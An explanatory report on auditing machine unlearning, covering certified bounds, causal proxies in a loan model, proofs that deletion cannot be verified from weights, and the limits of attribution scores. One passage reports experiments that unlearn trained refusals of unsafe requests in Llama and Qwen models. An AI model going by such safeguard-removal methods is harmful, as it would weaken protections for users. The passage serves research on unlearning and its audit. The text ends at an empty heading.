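# Testing whether machine unlearning has removed information: causal pathways, proxies and black-box audits

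## What an unlearning test has to show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen information, the target, no longer influences it, usually without retraining it from scratch. The target may be one person's record, a column of the input data or a fact that a chatbot can recite. Training spreads what it extracts from each example over the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an answer, so an engineer cannot find and delete the target as they would a row in a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) begins its warnings to policymakers with this contrast.

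Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; EUR-Lex, 2016) requires a company to erase personal data "without undue delay" when any of six grounds applies. Europeans exercise this right more than most other data rights, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, a report by the EU's data-protection authorities (EDPB, 2026). Other requests follow from a ban on using an attribute. For instance, a rule of the US consumer-finance regulator bars creditors from considering attributes such as race, religion or sex (CFPB, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). Developers also want to repair models that learned from corrupted data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) named this task, and *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) attempts it even when the original training data are no longer available.

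How much a developer can promise after unlearning depends on the method. Exact unlearning must produce a model from the same distribution as models trained on the retain set (the data that stays) without the forget set (the data that goes). The requirement concerns a distribution because training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known scheme called SISA, which splits the training data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the results. When somebody asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the sub-model whose shard held the record.

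Certified unlearning relaxes "the same distribution" to "nearly the same" and puts a number on "nearly". Write U for the unlearned model and R for the retrained reference, a model trained without the target. A method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. With ε = 5 the factor is 148, and the certificate is worth little. Most of the proofs also assume that the training error, plotted against the weights, forms a single bowl, which it does not in a deep network. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, count only a handful of certified methods that do without such an assumption.

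Approximate methods give no such guarantee. For example, the developer may train the model a little further on the retain set or increase its error on the forget set. Some writers also call certified methods "approximate", but the two are worth distinguishing because an auditor can try to refute a certificate. The appeal of approximate methods for large networks is that they need little compute, but without a proof, only a test can show whether they worked.

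### The target decides what counts as success

A model that has unlearned a training record should act as if it had never seen it, but it may still get the record right. A classifier trained without one photograph of a dog will most likely still label that photograph "dog", because it has seen thousands of other dogs. If an unlearned model fails on the photograph, it has moved away from the retrained reference. Machine-learning researchers commonly read Article 17 as requiring this kind of removal from the model itself, though Bogen and colleagues stress that how the article applies to trained models is still debated.

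Unlearning a feature must remove the model's dependence on one attribute, though everybody's records may stay in the training data. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *CAFÉ*, call this requirement causal non-influence. Changing the feature's value must not change the prediction, either through the feature's own column or through other inputs that depend on it. In practice, whoever sets the policy may tolerate a small remaining influence.

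A model that has unlearned a fact should neither state it nor be able to work it out. Retraining without the data to be forgotten is too weak a standard for this. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training set and the model could still draw something very like him, because generative models generalize beyond their examples. They doubt that such an open-ended target can be properly turned into a task for an algorithm. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, does treat the retrained model as the ideal, but it distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it in the output. This distinction matters for testing because a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" when asked for a fact may still use that fact to answer related questions.

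A claim that a model "passed" therefore means very little unless it names the criterion. Xue and colleagues cite a demonstration that the same model can pass one criterion for successful unlearning and fail another, and they worry that providers will publish whichever result looks better.

### Why ordinary test inputs cannot settle it

Suppose an auditor checks an unlearned model's answers on a thousand ordinary inputs, including the dog photograph. A model that retains traces of the photograph and a model never trained on it both answer "dog", and they may agree on the other 999 inputs too. Accuracy doesn't help distinguish them, because they can be equally accurate, and the test data has no label for whether a model retains traces of the photograph.

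Software testers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) says the problem arises when the result of a test case is extremely difficult or impossible to verify. Testers have partial substitutes for an oracle, and *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) lists two as the most influential. Differential testing runs two programs that should agree and looks for disagreements. Metamorphic testing runs a single program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. For example, a tester can tell that a calculator is broken if it gives different values for sin(x) and sin(π − x), even without knowing the correct value.

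Both ideas apply to unlearning. Differential testing compares an unlearned model with a retrained reference. It suits checking whether records have been removed, provided the auditor can obtain a reference. Metamorphic testing changes a feature and compares the two predictions. It needs no reference model, only a reason to think that the two inputs should get the same prediction.

If two inputs should receive the same prediction and do not, that one pair is enough to show that the model has failed. Even a thousand pairs that do receive the same prediction leave open what happens on the next one. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* that passing every test in their own approach does not prove that nothing leaks. There are also formal limits on proving deletion.

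### A loan model that no longer reads location

Everything in a metamorphic test hangs on which inputs belong together, and for a feature that is a question about cause and effect. The example with which Mazhar and Galhotra open *CAFÉ* makes this plain. A lender's default-risk model uses an applicant's income, credit score, precise location and commute distance. A policy change then forbids the use of location, and the lender removes that input. To put numbers on it, let the new model compute

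score = 0.01 × commute distance in km + r,

where r collects the terms that location does not affect. Now an applicant moves from A to B, which adds 20 km to the commute. The score rises by 0.20, although the location column is gone. If the score is a probability of default, that is easily the difference between a loan and a refusal.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly cause which others. Here, one arrow runs from location to commute distance and another from commute distance to the score. A missing arrow is also an assumption. No arrow runs from location to income, so on this graph moving house does not change what the applicant earns. Commute distance is a descendant of location, meaning a variable that location causes, directly or through other variables. The path from location through commute distance to the score is a channel.

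An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and updates only the variables it affects. Setting location to B means recomputing the commute and leaving income unchanged. This differs from comparing people who already live in A and B, because B's residents may also earn less if family wealth affects both income and address. Their average score might then be 0.30 higher than in A, but location causes only 0.20 of that difference, through the longer commute, and the other 0.10 comes from income.

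With these terms the possible measurements come apart:

- The direct effect is the change in the score when location changes and every other input stays fixed. Here it is exactly 0, since the model does not read location.
- The indirect effect is the change that reaches the model through location's descendants. Here it is 0.20.
- The total effect is the change when location changes and all its descendants respond. Here it is also 0.20.

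Direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect when a score adds up its terms, but they may not when inputs interact inside the model. An auditor who edits the location field and holds the other inputs fixed measures only the direct effect, finds that it is zero and approves the model without testing whether location affects the score through those other inputs.

Retraining from scratch on the same data without the location column may not solve the lender's problem, because the new model can learn the same formula. A retrained model, which is the ideal reference for a deleted record, can therefore fail the test for a deleted feature. The choice of locations also matters. If a third location, C, is as far from the applicant's workplace as A is, moving the applicant from A to C does not change the model's output, and an auditor who tried only that move would find no sign that the model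 still uses location.

Income in this example is a proxy but not a descendant. A proxy is any remaining input that carries information about the target, whether or not the target causes it. The literature does not always distinguish the two carefully. In *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, Mazhar and Galhotra describe a lung-disease model that must forget which hospital a patient attended. They list both the patient's zip code and the scanner's visual signature as sources of leakage about the hospital. But the hospital determines which scanner takes the picture, whereas the zip code helps determine which hospital the patient goes to. If the same patient went to another hospital, the image would change but the zip code would not. A test built on interventions will therefore detect leakage through the scanner but miss the zip code, even if the model can guess the hospital from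 it. Detecting the zip code as well requires a different test, one that measures information rather than causal effect.

A lender might also argue that the 0.20 is not a failure, because a long commute is a legitimate risk factor in its own right. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra treat every causal path from the forgotten feature as forbidden, though they acknowledge that work on causal fairness mostly permits some paths. The law can be narrower still. Under the CFPB's current commentary on US credit rules, a criterion that is neutral on its face is banned only insofar as it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on that basis. A test can measure the size of an indirect effect, but whether that effect breaks the promise depends on what was promised, which the request has to state before anybody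 runs the test.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

At minimum, an auditor can see the current model's answers. This is enough to test the loan model if the auditor also has a causal graph and data for estimating how location changes the commute. The auditor submits the applicant at locations A and B and compares the scores.

If the old model is also available, its answers provide a baseline. For example, if the same change raises the old model's score by 0.50 and the new model's by 0.20, unlearning has removed 60% of the effect. This comparison is useful when the standard requires reducing the effect rather than eliminating it. However, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used differences between the two models to infer or reconstruct the records that people had asked to have deleted.

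Activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and answer, can hold traces of a target that do not appear in the answers. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) therefore ranks checks on behaviour alone as the lowest level of assurance. That ranking is persuasive for facts, because another prompt may reveal the trace. It is less persuasive for features, because the criterion in *CAFÉ* allows a model to keep encoding location as long as its predictions do not respond to it.

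An auditor who has the weights can modify the model and check whether the forgotten information returns. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) formally defines an audit as a procedure that takes the unlearned model, some queries, the retain set and the inputs of the forget set, and returns a modified model. If an audit reduces the model's error on the forget set from 0.9 to 0.1, most of the information was still there. Unlearning methods that work by adding an instruction to the prompt fail this test because they leave the weights unchanged and the auditor can remove the instruction.

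The right to rerun training is a different kind of access. Sarmasarkar and colleagues let their auditor repeatedly train and unlearn with randomly chosen forget sets, then guess from each finished model which data had been in it. An auditor who guesses reliably better than chance has evidence against the unlearning procedure. However, this tests only the procedure, and a provider with a sound one may still not have run it on the model that customers use.

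Sarmasarkar and colleagues call this access "black-box" because their auditor can run the training and unlearning algorithms at will without looking inside them. The auditor also gets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In *CAFÉ*, Mazhar and Galhotra use the same term for an auditor who sees only a deployed model's predictions. An outsider with a paid account at an AI provider has only the second kind of access, so they cannot carry out the first kind of audit.

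## Proofs about what can be verified after deletion

A developer who deletes a record usually tries to match the retrained reference, and a certified method allows a margin of difference from it. Apart from an allowance δ, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or vice versa. The strength of the guarantee depends on ε and δ.

### What ε and δ mean

Suppose δ = 0 and an auditor receives a single model, with a coin toss deciding whether it comes from the unlearning procedure or from retraining. The certificate limits how often any auditor can correctly guess which, whatever they compute from the weights.

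| ε | Largest likelihood ratio, e^ε | Best possible rate of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

At ε = 0.1, the auditor can guess a model's origin barely better than chance. At ε = 10, the certificate allows the origin to be almost obvious, though the method may in fact leak much less than that. The factor e^ε bounds a ratio of probabilities. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes it as a bound on the probability of telling the two models apart, which can't be literally right because e^ε is never below 1.

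The δ covers outcomes for which the bound on the ratio may fail altogether. A developer who retrains properly for 99 requests in 100 and ignores the rest, chosen at random, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. If 10,000 people ask for deletion, the developer ignores about 100 of the requests.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced this kind of certificate as a middle way between two older options, retraining and differential privacy. Retraining for every request trivially gives ε = 0 but takes too much computation for many models. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, so there is little to remove later. It is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary, and it greatly reduces accuracy even when ε is large.

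Certificates also differ in what they compare the unlearned model with. Guo and colleagues use a model retrained without the record. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) follows a definition by Sekhari and colleagues, which uses a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning algorithm, with an empty deletion request. Under that definition, an algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same fixed weights gets a perfect ε = 0, although its output is useless. Researchers therefore also report the deletion capacity, which is the number of records the algorithm can delete before the model's expected error on new data rises by more than a set amount.

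In both versions, the probabilities are taken over repeated executions of a procedure. An auditor usually has only one model, produced by one execution, and cannot determine the distribution of outcomes from it.

### The same weights with and without a record

There is a more basic obstacle to reading a deletion off the weights, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) set out in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of b records, computes for each one the gradient g (the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the error fastest), and updates the weights w by the average:

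w_new = w − η · (g₁ + … + g_b)/b,

where η is the step size. Only the average enters. If three records pull on some weight with strengths 2, 4 and 9, the average is 5, and three other records with strengths 3, 5 and 7 give the same average. Both batches leave the same weight behind, and nobody can tell from it whether the record with the 9 was there.

A real network has many thousands of weights or more, and the averages would have to agree on all of them at once. But the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so a verifier has to accept any step that they can reproduce to within some tolerance τ.

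Thudi and colleagues prove that, given a tolerance, substitutes exist. Suppose two training sets consist of batches of b records, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The second set has n batches, training lasts at most m steps, and α is the number of possible training runs on the first set. Let σ² be the largest variance of a single record's update at any point that training can reach, and write q = σ²/(bτ²). Then the second set can replace the first at every step of every run, to within 2τ, with probability at least

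[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα).

As the batches grow, q goes to 0 and the bound goes to 1. So for any tolerance above zero, almost every finite dataset is part of a larger finite dataset that another dataset, with none of the same records, could replace. The same weights, and the same sequence of intermediate weights, are then compatible with training either with or without a given record.

This is an existence proof, and its conditions are far from everyday practice. With σ² = 1 and τ = 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing unless each batch holds more than a million records. Thudi and colleagues say they have not shown what the examples look like. Their experiments are closer to practice. They reproduced individual training steps of a small handwritten-digit classifier without the deleted record, with an error of around 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000. They tested a sample of single steps and left larger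 models to future work.

A record in a batch of 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of the step, and records are easiest to substitute when each has the least effect on the step. Thudi and colleagues suggest that such a run may also leak less about individual records. That would make the result less worrying for the person who asked for deletion, but it doesn't help the auditor.

Some approximate methods count as successful when the unlearned weights are close to weights that training without the record could have produced. By that criterion, an owner could leave the model unchanged and declare the record forgotten. A training log, which lists the batch and the resulting weights at every step, is not enough to prove deletion either. Such logs were a defence against model thieves, who have only the finished model and would have to invent a whole training history. The owner already has the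 true history and needs to alter only the steps that involved the record.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can only audit whether the procedure has the properties needed to remove a record and whether the owner ran it. They extend this to certified methods, because a certificate for an algorithm is useless if the owner ran a different one. Cryptographic proofs of which data went into a computation would help, but the owner could run the computation correctly on substitute data, so someone would also have to control where the data came from.

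One can object that "could have arisen without the record" is a very weak property. A fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, but anyone who saw this would suspect the coin. The (ε, δ) definition compares how likely a model is with and without the record, so showing that a substitute is possible does not refute it. The objection is a sound defence of the definition, but an audit would need those probabilities, which are properties of the procedure that produced the model.

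### How rare the substitutes are

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) ask how much of the space of possible records would produce nearly the same gradient as the deleted one.

In linear regression, where the model predicts y from a list of d numbers x, the gradient for one record is its prediction error times x. A substitute with exactly the same gradient must therefore point in the same direction as x, and its label must fit as well. Such points form thin curves in a (d + 1)-dimensional space and have zero volume. With a tolerance τ, their share of a cylinder with radius R and height 2R is at most

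(d/(d − 1)) · τ/R².

For d = 10, R = 1 and τ = 0.001, this bound is about 0.1%. For small tolerances the bound shrinks much faster, in proportion to τ^d, so in ten dimensions a tenfold smaller tolerance makes it ten billion times smaller. Networks with one hidden layer behave similarly.

For smooth models in general, the volume is at most a constant times τ^((d − r)/2), where r is the number of directions in which a record can change while its gradient hardly changes. Dixit and colleagues have to assume that r is less than d everywhere in the region they study. If r is d − 1, the exponent is one half, so making the tolerance τ a hundred times smaller shrinks the bound only tenfold.

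They also show that drawing records at random from a well-behaved distribution will almost never produce a substitute. They infer that a cheating owner would need highly unusual data points, which an auditor could catch with statistical tests on the batches the owner claims to have used. Experiments also offer some hope of detecting tampering. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how an owner who tampers with a log has to blame any remaining mismatch on hardware and software. According to Dixit and colleagues, earlier tests found that substituted batches typically leave larger errors than hardware and software do.

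The argument is weakest where it moves from "rare" to "unusual-looking". A near-copy of the deleted record has nearly the same gradient and looks just as ordinary as the record did. In the experiments of Thudi and colleagues, every substitute batch consisted of genuine records from the retain set, so a test that looks for odd data points would have found none. A test would have to detect unusual combinations of records. A tiny probability per batch also doesn't rule out suitable substitutes, because there are more than 10^2,200 ways to choose 1,000 records out of 60,000.

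Dixit and colleagues also find that their bound loosens as batches grow. If only one record in a batch of B is replaced, the new record's gradient may differ from the original's by up to B times the tolerance, so in a large enough batch any replacement will work. The theorem of Thudi and colleagues applies in this large-batch case. The analysis by Dixit and colleagues covers only a single step and leaves open what an owner could do by letting the weights drift and correcting them later.

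So the reply makes a falsified log seem harder to get away with, at least for small batches. It does not change the argument about weights, because every test it proposes needs the batches that the owner says they used, and an auditor who has only the model cannot run those tests.

### Unlearning from the forget set alone

The ambiguity is also a problem for honest developers. Many methods for large models use only the current model and the forget set, because using the retain set is expensive or the developer no longer has it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that whether this approach can work depends on the learning method, because two datasets may produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

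Suppose, as a toy example, that the "model" is the largest number in the data. The datasets {3, 9} and {7, 9} both give 9. If someone asks to delete the 9, retraining would give 3 for the first dataset and 7 for the second, but an algorithm given only the model and the request has the same input in both cases. If it returns 5, it is wrong by 2 either way, and any other answer is worse for one of the datasets. If the model is the mean instead, a developer who has stored it and the number of records can remove any one record's contribution exactly.

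Radić and colleagues derive lower bounds of this kind for several standard learning algorithms. They also prove lower bounds on how much a model must memorize about its training data to handle arbitrary deletion requests this way. This is a problem for privacy because a model built for easy deletion may have to store more about people than an ordinary one.

The order of training matters too. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study models trained in stages, as chatbots are, for example on general text, then instructions, then safety examples. They define retrain equivalence as keeping the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions below a set tolerance. They call an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients on the forget set.

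Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One model learns dataset A and then B, the other B and then A, and each stage penalizes moving far from the weights of the stage before. The two models end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same k records by gradient ascent, which increases the error on those records step by step. When one subtracts one model's update from the other's, the labels cancel, and the difference in weights after t steps is

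Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where X holds the inputs of the k records and I is the identity matrix. In directions that these inputs span, every step multiplies the difference by a factor above 1. In all other directions it stays as it was. For data from continuous distributions, the initial difference Δ₀ has some component in the growing directions with probability 1, so the two models' predictions on a large enough test set eventually drift apart exponentially.

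Suppose two predictions start 0.01 apart and the gap grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps the gap is about 1.17, so any single retrained reference must be at least 0.58 away from one of them. A local method that doesn't know the training order therefore can't be right for both histories.

Repeating the original order during retraining would give each model its own reference. At best, this solves the problem only for short unlearning runs, because the two references are a fixed distance apart while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing. But developers avoid long runs of gradient ascent because they severely damage a language model, so the practical question is what happens in the first few steps.

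Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They trained each model in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages kept their order. They then applied unlearning to the refusals in every version with the same settings, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler local methods.

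With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell by 14.9 when the model had learned the refusals first, by 7.2 and 8.2 when it had learned them second and third, and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. By the paper's scores, the most recently learned refusals were forgotten most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

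A smaller experiment is more troubling for auditors who test by asking questions. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two differently worded compliant answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely. In the remaining four, only the unlearned wording did. An auditor who checks only the unlearned wording would see success in all six.

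These experiments include no retrained models, so they measure how far the outcomes differ from one another, but not which comes closest to the ideal. Most configurations ran only once because of the cost, although four repetitions on a small Qwen model showed narrow error bands over the first few steps. The theorem does not cover methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training or come with a certificate. Within those limits, a good test result for an unlearning method on one model does not carry over to a model with a different training history, even if the data and code are the same.

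### A retrained model can still use a deleted feature

So far, this report has treated retraining as an ideal that is hard to reach or to verify. When the goal is to remove a feature, even retraining without it may not be enough. The lender's model, for example, no longer uses an applicant's location but still uses the commute, which can reveal location. A small calculation shows how much information can remain through such a proxy, and that retraining may even strengthen that channel.

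Let L be how far out of town an applicant lives, and let the commute be C = L + u, where u reflects where the applicant works. L and u are independent, each with variance 1. Suppose the true risk is 0.2 L + 0.1 C plus noise. A linear model trained on L and C learns these two coefficients. If L rises by 1, the score rises by 0.2 directly and by 0.1 through the commute, for a total effect of 0.3.

Now the lender drops L and retrains. The commute partly reveals L, so the new model gives it some of the credit that L used to get. Its coefficient becomes

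0.1 + 0.2 × Cov(L, C)/Var(C) = 0.1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.2.

The direct effect is now zero, but the indirect effect has doubled, so the total has fallen only from 0.3 to 0.2. If everybody worked in the same place, u would not vary, the coefficient would be 0.3, and retraining would have removed nothing.

This model matches the retrained reference exactly, with ε = 0 and δ = 0, because it is the retrained reference. Mazhar and Galhotra report that some influence also survives retraining on real census data, and that checks of the direct input miss it. Conversely, a model that ignores both location and commute passes the test for a feature but would fail a comparison with the retrained model, because its predictions differ.

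### What is left to experiment

Proofs show that nobody can establish from the weights alone that a record was absent from training, and that no method given only the model and the forget set can match retraining for every learning algorithm and training history. Retraining without a feature's column does not show that the feature has lost its influence.

But these proofs show only what can happen for some dataset or some order of training. They don't show that a particular model still depends on its target, or by how much. In the lender's case the dependence was 0.2 because the variances were equal, but with real applicants someone would have to measure it.

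Certificates also need to be checked by measurement. A proof gives an upper limit on ε under its assumptions, and auditors who can repeat the training can estimate a lower limit from how often they guess correctly. If a developer certifies ε = 1 and auditors show that it is at least 1.5, either an assumption fails for this model or the code does not do what the proof describes.

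## Attribution scores and the influence they miss

An attribution score assigns part of a prediction, or of a model's accuracy, to one input feature. An auditor can compute it from a trained model and existing data, without retraining or a causal graph, so it is an obvious first test of feature unlearning. If the lender's model has stopped using location, location should have a score of zero.

### How to compute the scores

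Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one column of the data. The auditor computes the model's average error on applicants with known outcomes, shuffles the column so that each applicant gets somebody else's value, and computes the error again. The increase is the column's importance. For a linear model whose errors are uncorrelated with the column, the mean squared error rises by

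2 × w² × Var(x),

where w is the weight on the column x. In the loan model, commute distance has a weight of 0.01 per km. If commutes have a standard deviation of 10 km, the importance of commute distance is 2 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.02.

Because this score depends on accuracy, it can miss an input that changes the model's predictions without improving them. For example, a model might add 0.10 to its prediction for every applicant with an odd case number, although case numbers are unrelated to default. Shuffling the case numbers changes many predictions but leaves the average error the same, so the importance score is zero even though the model uses them. An unlearning test should therefore compare both predictions and errors before and after shuffling.

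Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a single prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the inputs in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary over the data. Adding input i to the set changes this average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of the change can depend on which inputs were already in the set, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the n inputs could arrive:

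φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here F is the set of all inputs, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The values φ add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula shrinks to

φ_i = w_i × (x_i − E[x_i]).

If the average commute is 20 km, an applicant who lives at A and commutes 10 km gets an attribution score of −0.10 for the commute. If the same applicant moves to B, 30 km from work, the score becomes +0.10. Auditors usually average the absolute values over many applicants to get one score per input.

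There are two ways to let the other inputs vary. Observational SHAP draws them from applicants who share the values in S, while interventional SHAP draws them from all applicants. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025), the interventional version is more common because the observational version is hard to sample. The name "interventional" can mislead in an unlearning audit, because the intervention changes a field in the model's input, and changing the location field does not change the applicant's commute.

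Direct perturbation is the simplest check. The auditor changes one field, holds the others fixed and compares the two predictions, which gives the direct effect. Gu, Ong and colleagues, in *Ferrari*, turn this into a score that they call feature sensitivity:

s = E[ ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖ ],

where f is the model and δ is random noise on the target's input only. In a linear model with one numerical target, s is just the absolute value of the target's weight.

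### Heatmaps and scores as evidence of unlearning

In *Verifying Machine Unlearning with Explainable AI*, Pujol Vidal, Johansen and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to use attribution to verify unlearning. Their model counted people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in thermal images of a harbour front, and the goal was to make it stop counting people. They removed people from the counts in the training labels and retrained one model from scratch as a reference. They also made four unlearned models by training the original further on the new labels. For three of these, they first pruned, reset or added noise to some of the weights.

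For each image, they computed a heatmap H of how much each area mattered to the count. A mask M had the value 1 inside the boxes around people and 0 elsewhere. Their heatmap coverage is the share of the heat that falls inside the boxes, averaged over the images:

coverage = average of sum(H × M) / sum(H).

A second score, attention shift, is the standard deviation of the difference between the heatmaps before and after unlearning, again averaged over the images.

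The boxes around people received 0.40% of the heat in the original model, 0.12% in the retrained one and between 0.20% and 0.28% in the four unlearned ones. Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that traces of the human patterns remained in the unlearned models. These traces were less apparent from the counting errors, which averaged 0.57 to 0.61 objects per image for the unlearned models and 0.55 for the retrained one.

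These percentages are hard to interpret, though. Even the model that counted people had less than half a percent of its heat on them, probably in part because people are small in these images. Many bicycles have a rider, so heat on a bicycle can fall inside a person's box. A model may also need to recognize people to leave them out of the count. The researchers caution that there is no consensus on how well such explanations work.

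For tabular data, developers use attribution scores directly. Gu and colleagues removed marital status from a model trained on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and judged the result partly by the feature's sensitivity score. Their unlearning method minimizes that same quantity, so a low value mainly shows that the optimization succeeded. Adult also has a relationship column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a model can ignore the marital-status column and still get most of the same information.

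Yang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Feature Unlearning*, shuffle the target's column in the training data and then train the model a little further. Two of their eight measures are based on SHAP, and another is whether the predictions change when the target's column is shuffled again. Yang and colleagues report SHAP scores close to zero for the target. They also prove, under their assumptions, that the other features almost surely have the same Shapley values as in a model retrained without the target. That is a good result if the goal is to match the retrained model. But in the previous section's calculation, retraining without location doubled the weight on the commute, and a method that reproduces the retrained model also reproduces that doubled weight.

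### The commute gets the credit

In the loan model without a location column, all these checks give location a score of zero. The table shows the scores for the applicant who moves from A to B, which is 20 km farther from work.

| Input | Permutation importance | Change in SHAP value | Direct perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commute distance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The checks attribute the whole 0.20 to commute distance, and none of the numbers link it to location. Commute distance also depends on where an applicant works, so one who changes jobs without moving house can get the same 0.20. An auditor therefore can't tell from the commute-distance score how much of it comes from where people live.

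The problem is clearest when a proxy is perfect. If all applicants work in the same place, the distance they live from town (L) equals the distance they commute (C). The formulas 0.3 L and 0.3 C then give identical scores for each applicant. If L has a variance of 1, location's permutation importance is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 under the first formula and 0 under the second. A developer could pass the check by moving the weight from L to C, without changing any decision.

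Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, show that a variable can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another. They propose reporting the range of importance over all the well-performing models in a class. The lender would learn from this range that location is replaceable, but not whether the deployed model still responds to location, because the range describes the whole class.

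Observational SHAP is a partial exception to the zeros, if the auditor still has the location data. Take the retrained model from the previous section, with score 0.2 C and C = L + u, and let L and u average zero. Knowing L alone moves the expected score to 0.2 L, whereas learning L after C changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ_L = ½ × 0.2 L + ½ × 0 = 0.1 L.

So location gets half of its true effect, and commute distance gets the other half. However, location would also get credit if wealthier people happened to live at A and the model used only income. The model could then fail the audit even though location has no causal effect on it.

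### Effects that cancel

A model can also have more than one channel. Let the lender's new model include the applicant's rent:

score = 0.01 × commute in km + 0.0005 × monthly rent in euros + r,

where r again collects the terms that location does not affect. Moving from A to B adds 20 km to the commute and saves 380 euros in rent. The first channel adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.19, so the net effect is 0.01. An auditor who measures only the total effect, with a tolerance of 0.05, will pass the model. SHAP would give both commute distance and rent sizeable scores, but an auditor who doesn't know that both depend on location has no reason to connect them.

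How far the two channels offset each other depends on the housing market. If rents at B rise until the move saves only 80 euros, the second channel subtracts 0.04 and the net effect becomes 0.16. The audit is then out of date, even though the lender has not changed the model. Even at current rents, the effect is 0.20 for a homeowner who moves from A to B and pays no rent at either address.

If the lender promised only that moving house would barely change the scores of today's applicants, a net effect of 0.01 meets that promise for those who rent on these terms. Mazhar and Galhotra take a similar approach in *CAFÉ*, which judges a model by the total effect and uses the separate channels for diagnosis. But if the lender promised that the model no longer depends on location, it has broken that promise, because location still affects the score through two channels. A pass based on the total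 effect should at least expire when the population or the prices change.

### Effects on a few people

An average can hide a large effect on a small group. Say the model charges 0.015 per km to applicants with a short credit history, who make up a tenth of the population, and 0.001 per km to everyone else. The 20 km move then raises the score by 0.30 in the small group and by 0.02 in the rest. The average is

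0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048.

This model passes with a tolerance of 0.05, although the effect is six times the tolerance for one applicant in ten. A small audit may miss this group entirely, since a random sample of 20 applicants has a 12% chance of including nobody from it. Averages of signed effects are even worse. If a move adds 0.20 for half of the applicants and subtracts 0.20 for the other half, the average is zero. Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation, but it can still hide a large effect on a small group.

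This weakness comes from averaging, so a causal test that reports one average has it too. The auditor can split the results by group, but has to know which groups to look at. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and most will contain too few applicants for a reliable average. Looking at the spread of the individual effects takes less work. In this example the 95th percentile is 0.30, so the auditor can detect the problem without knowing whom it affects.

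### A proof of concept on three datasets

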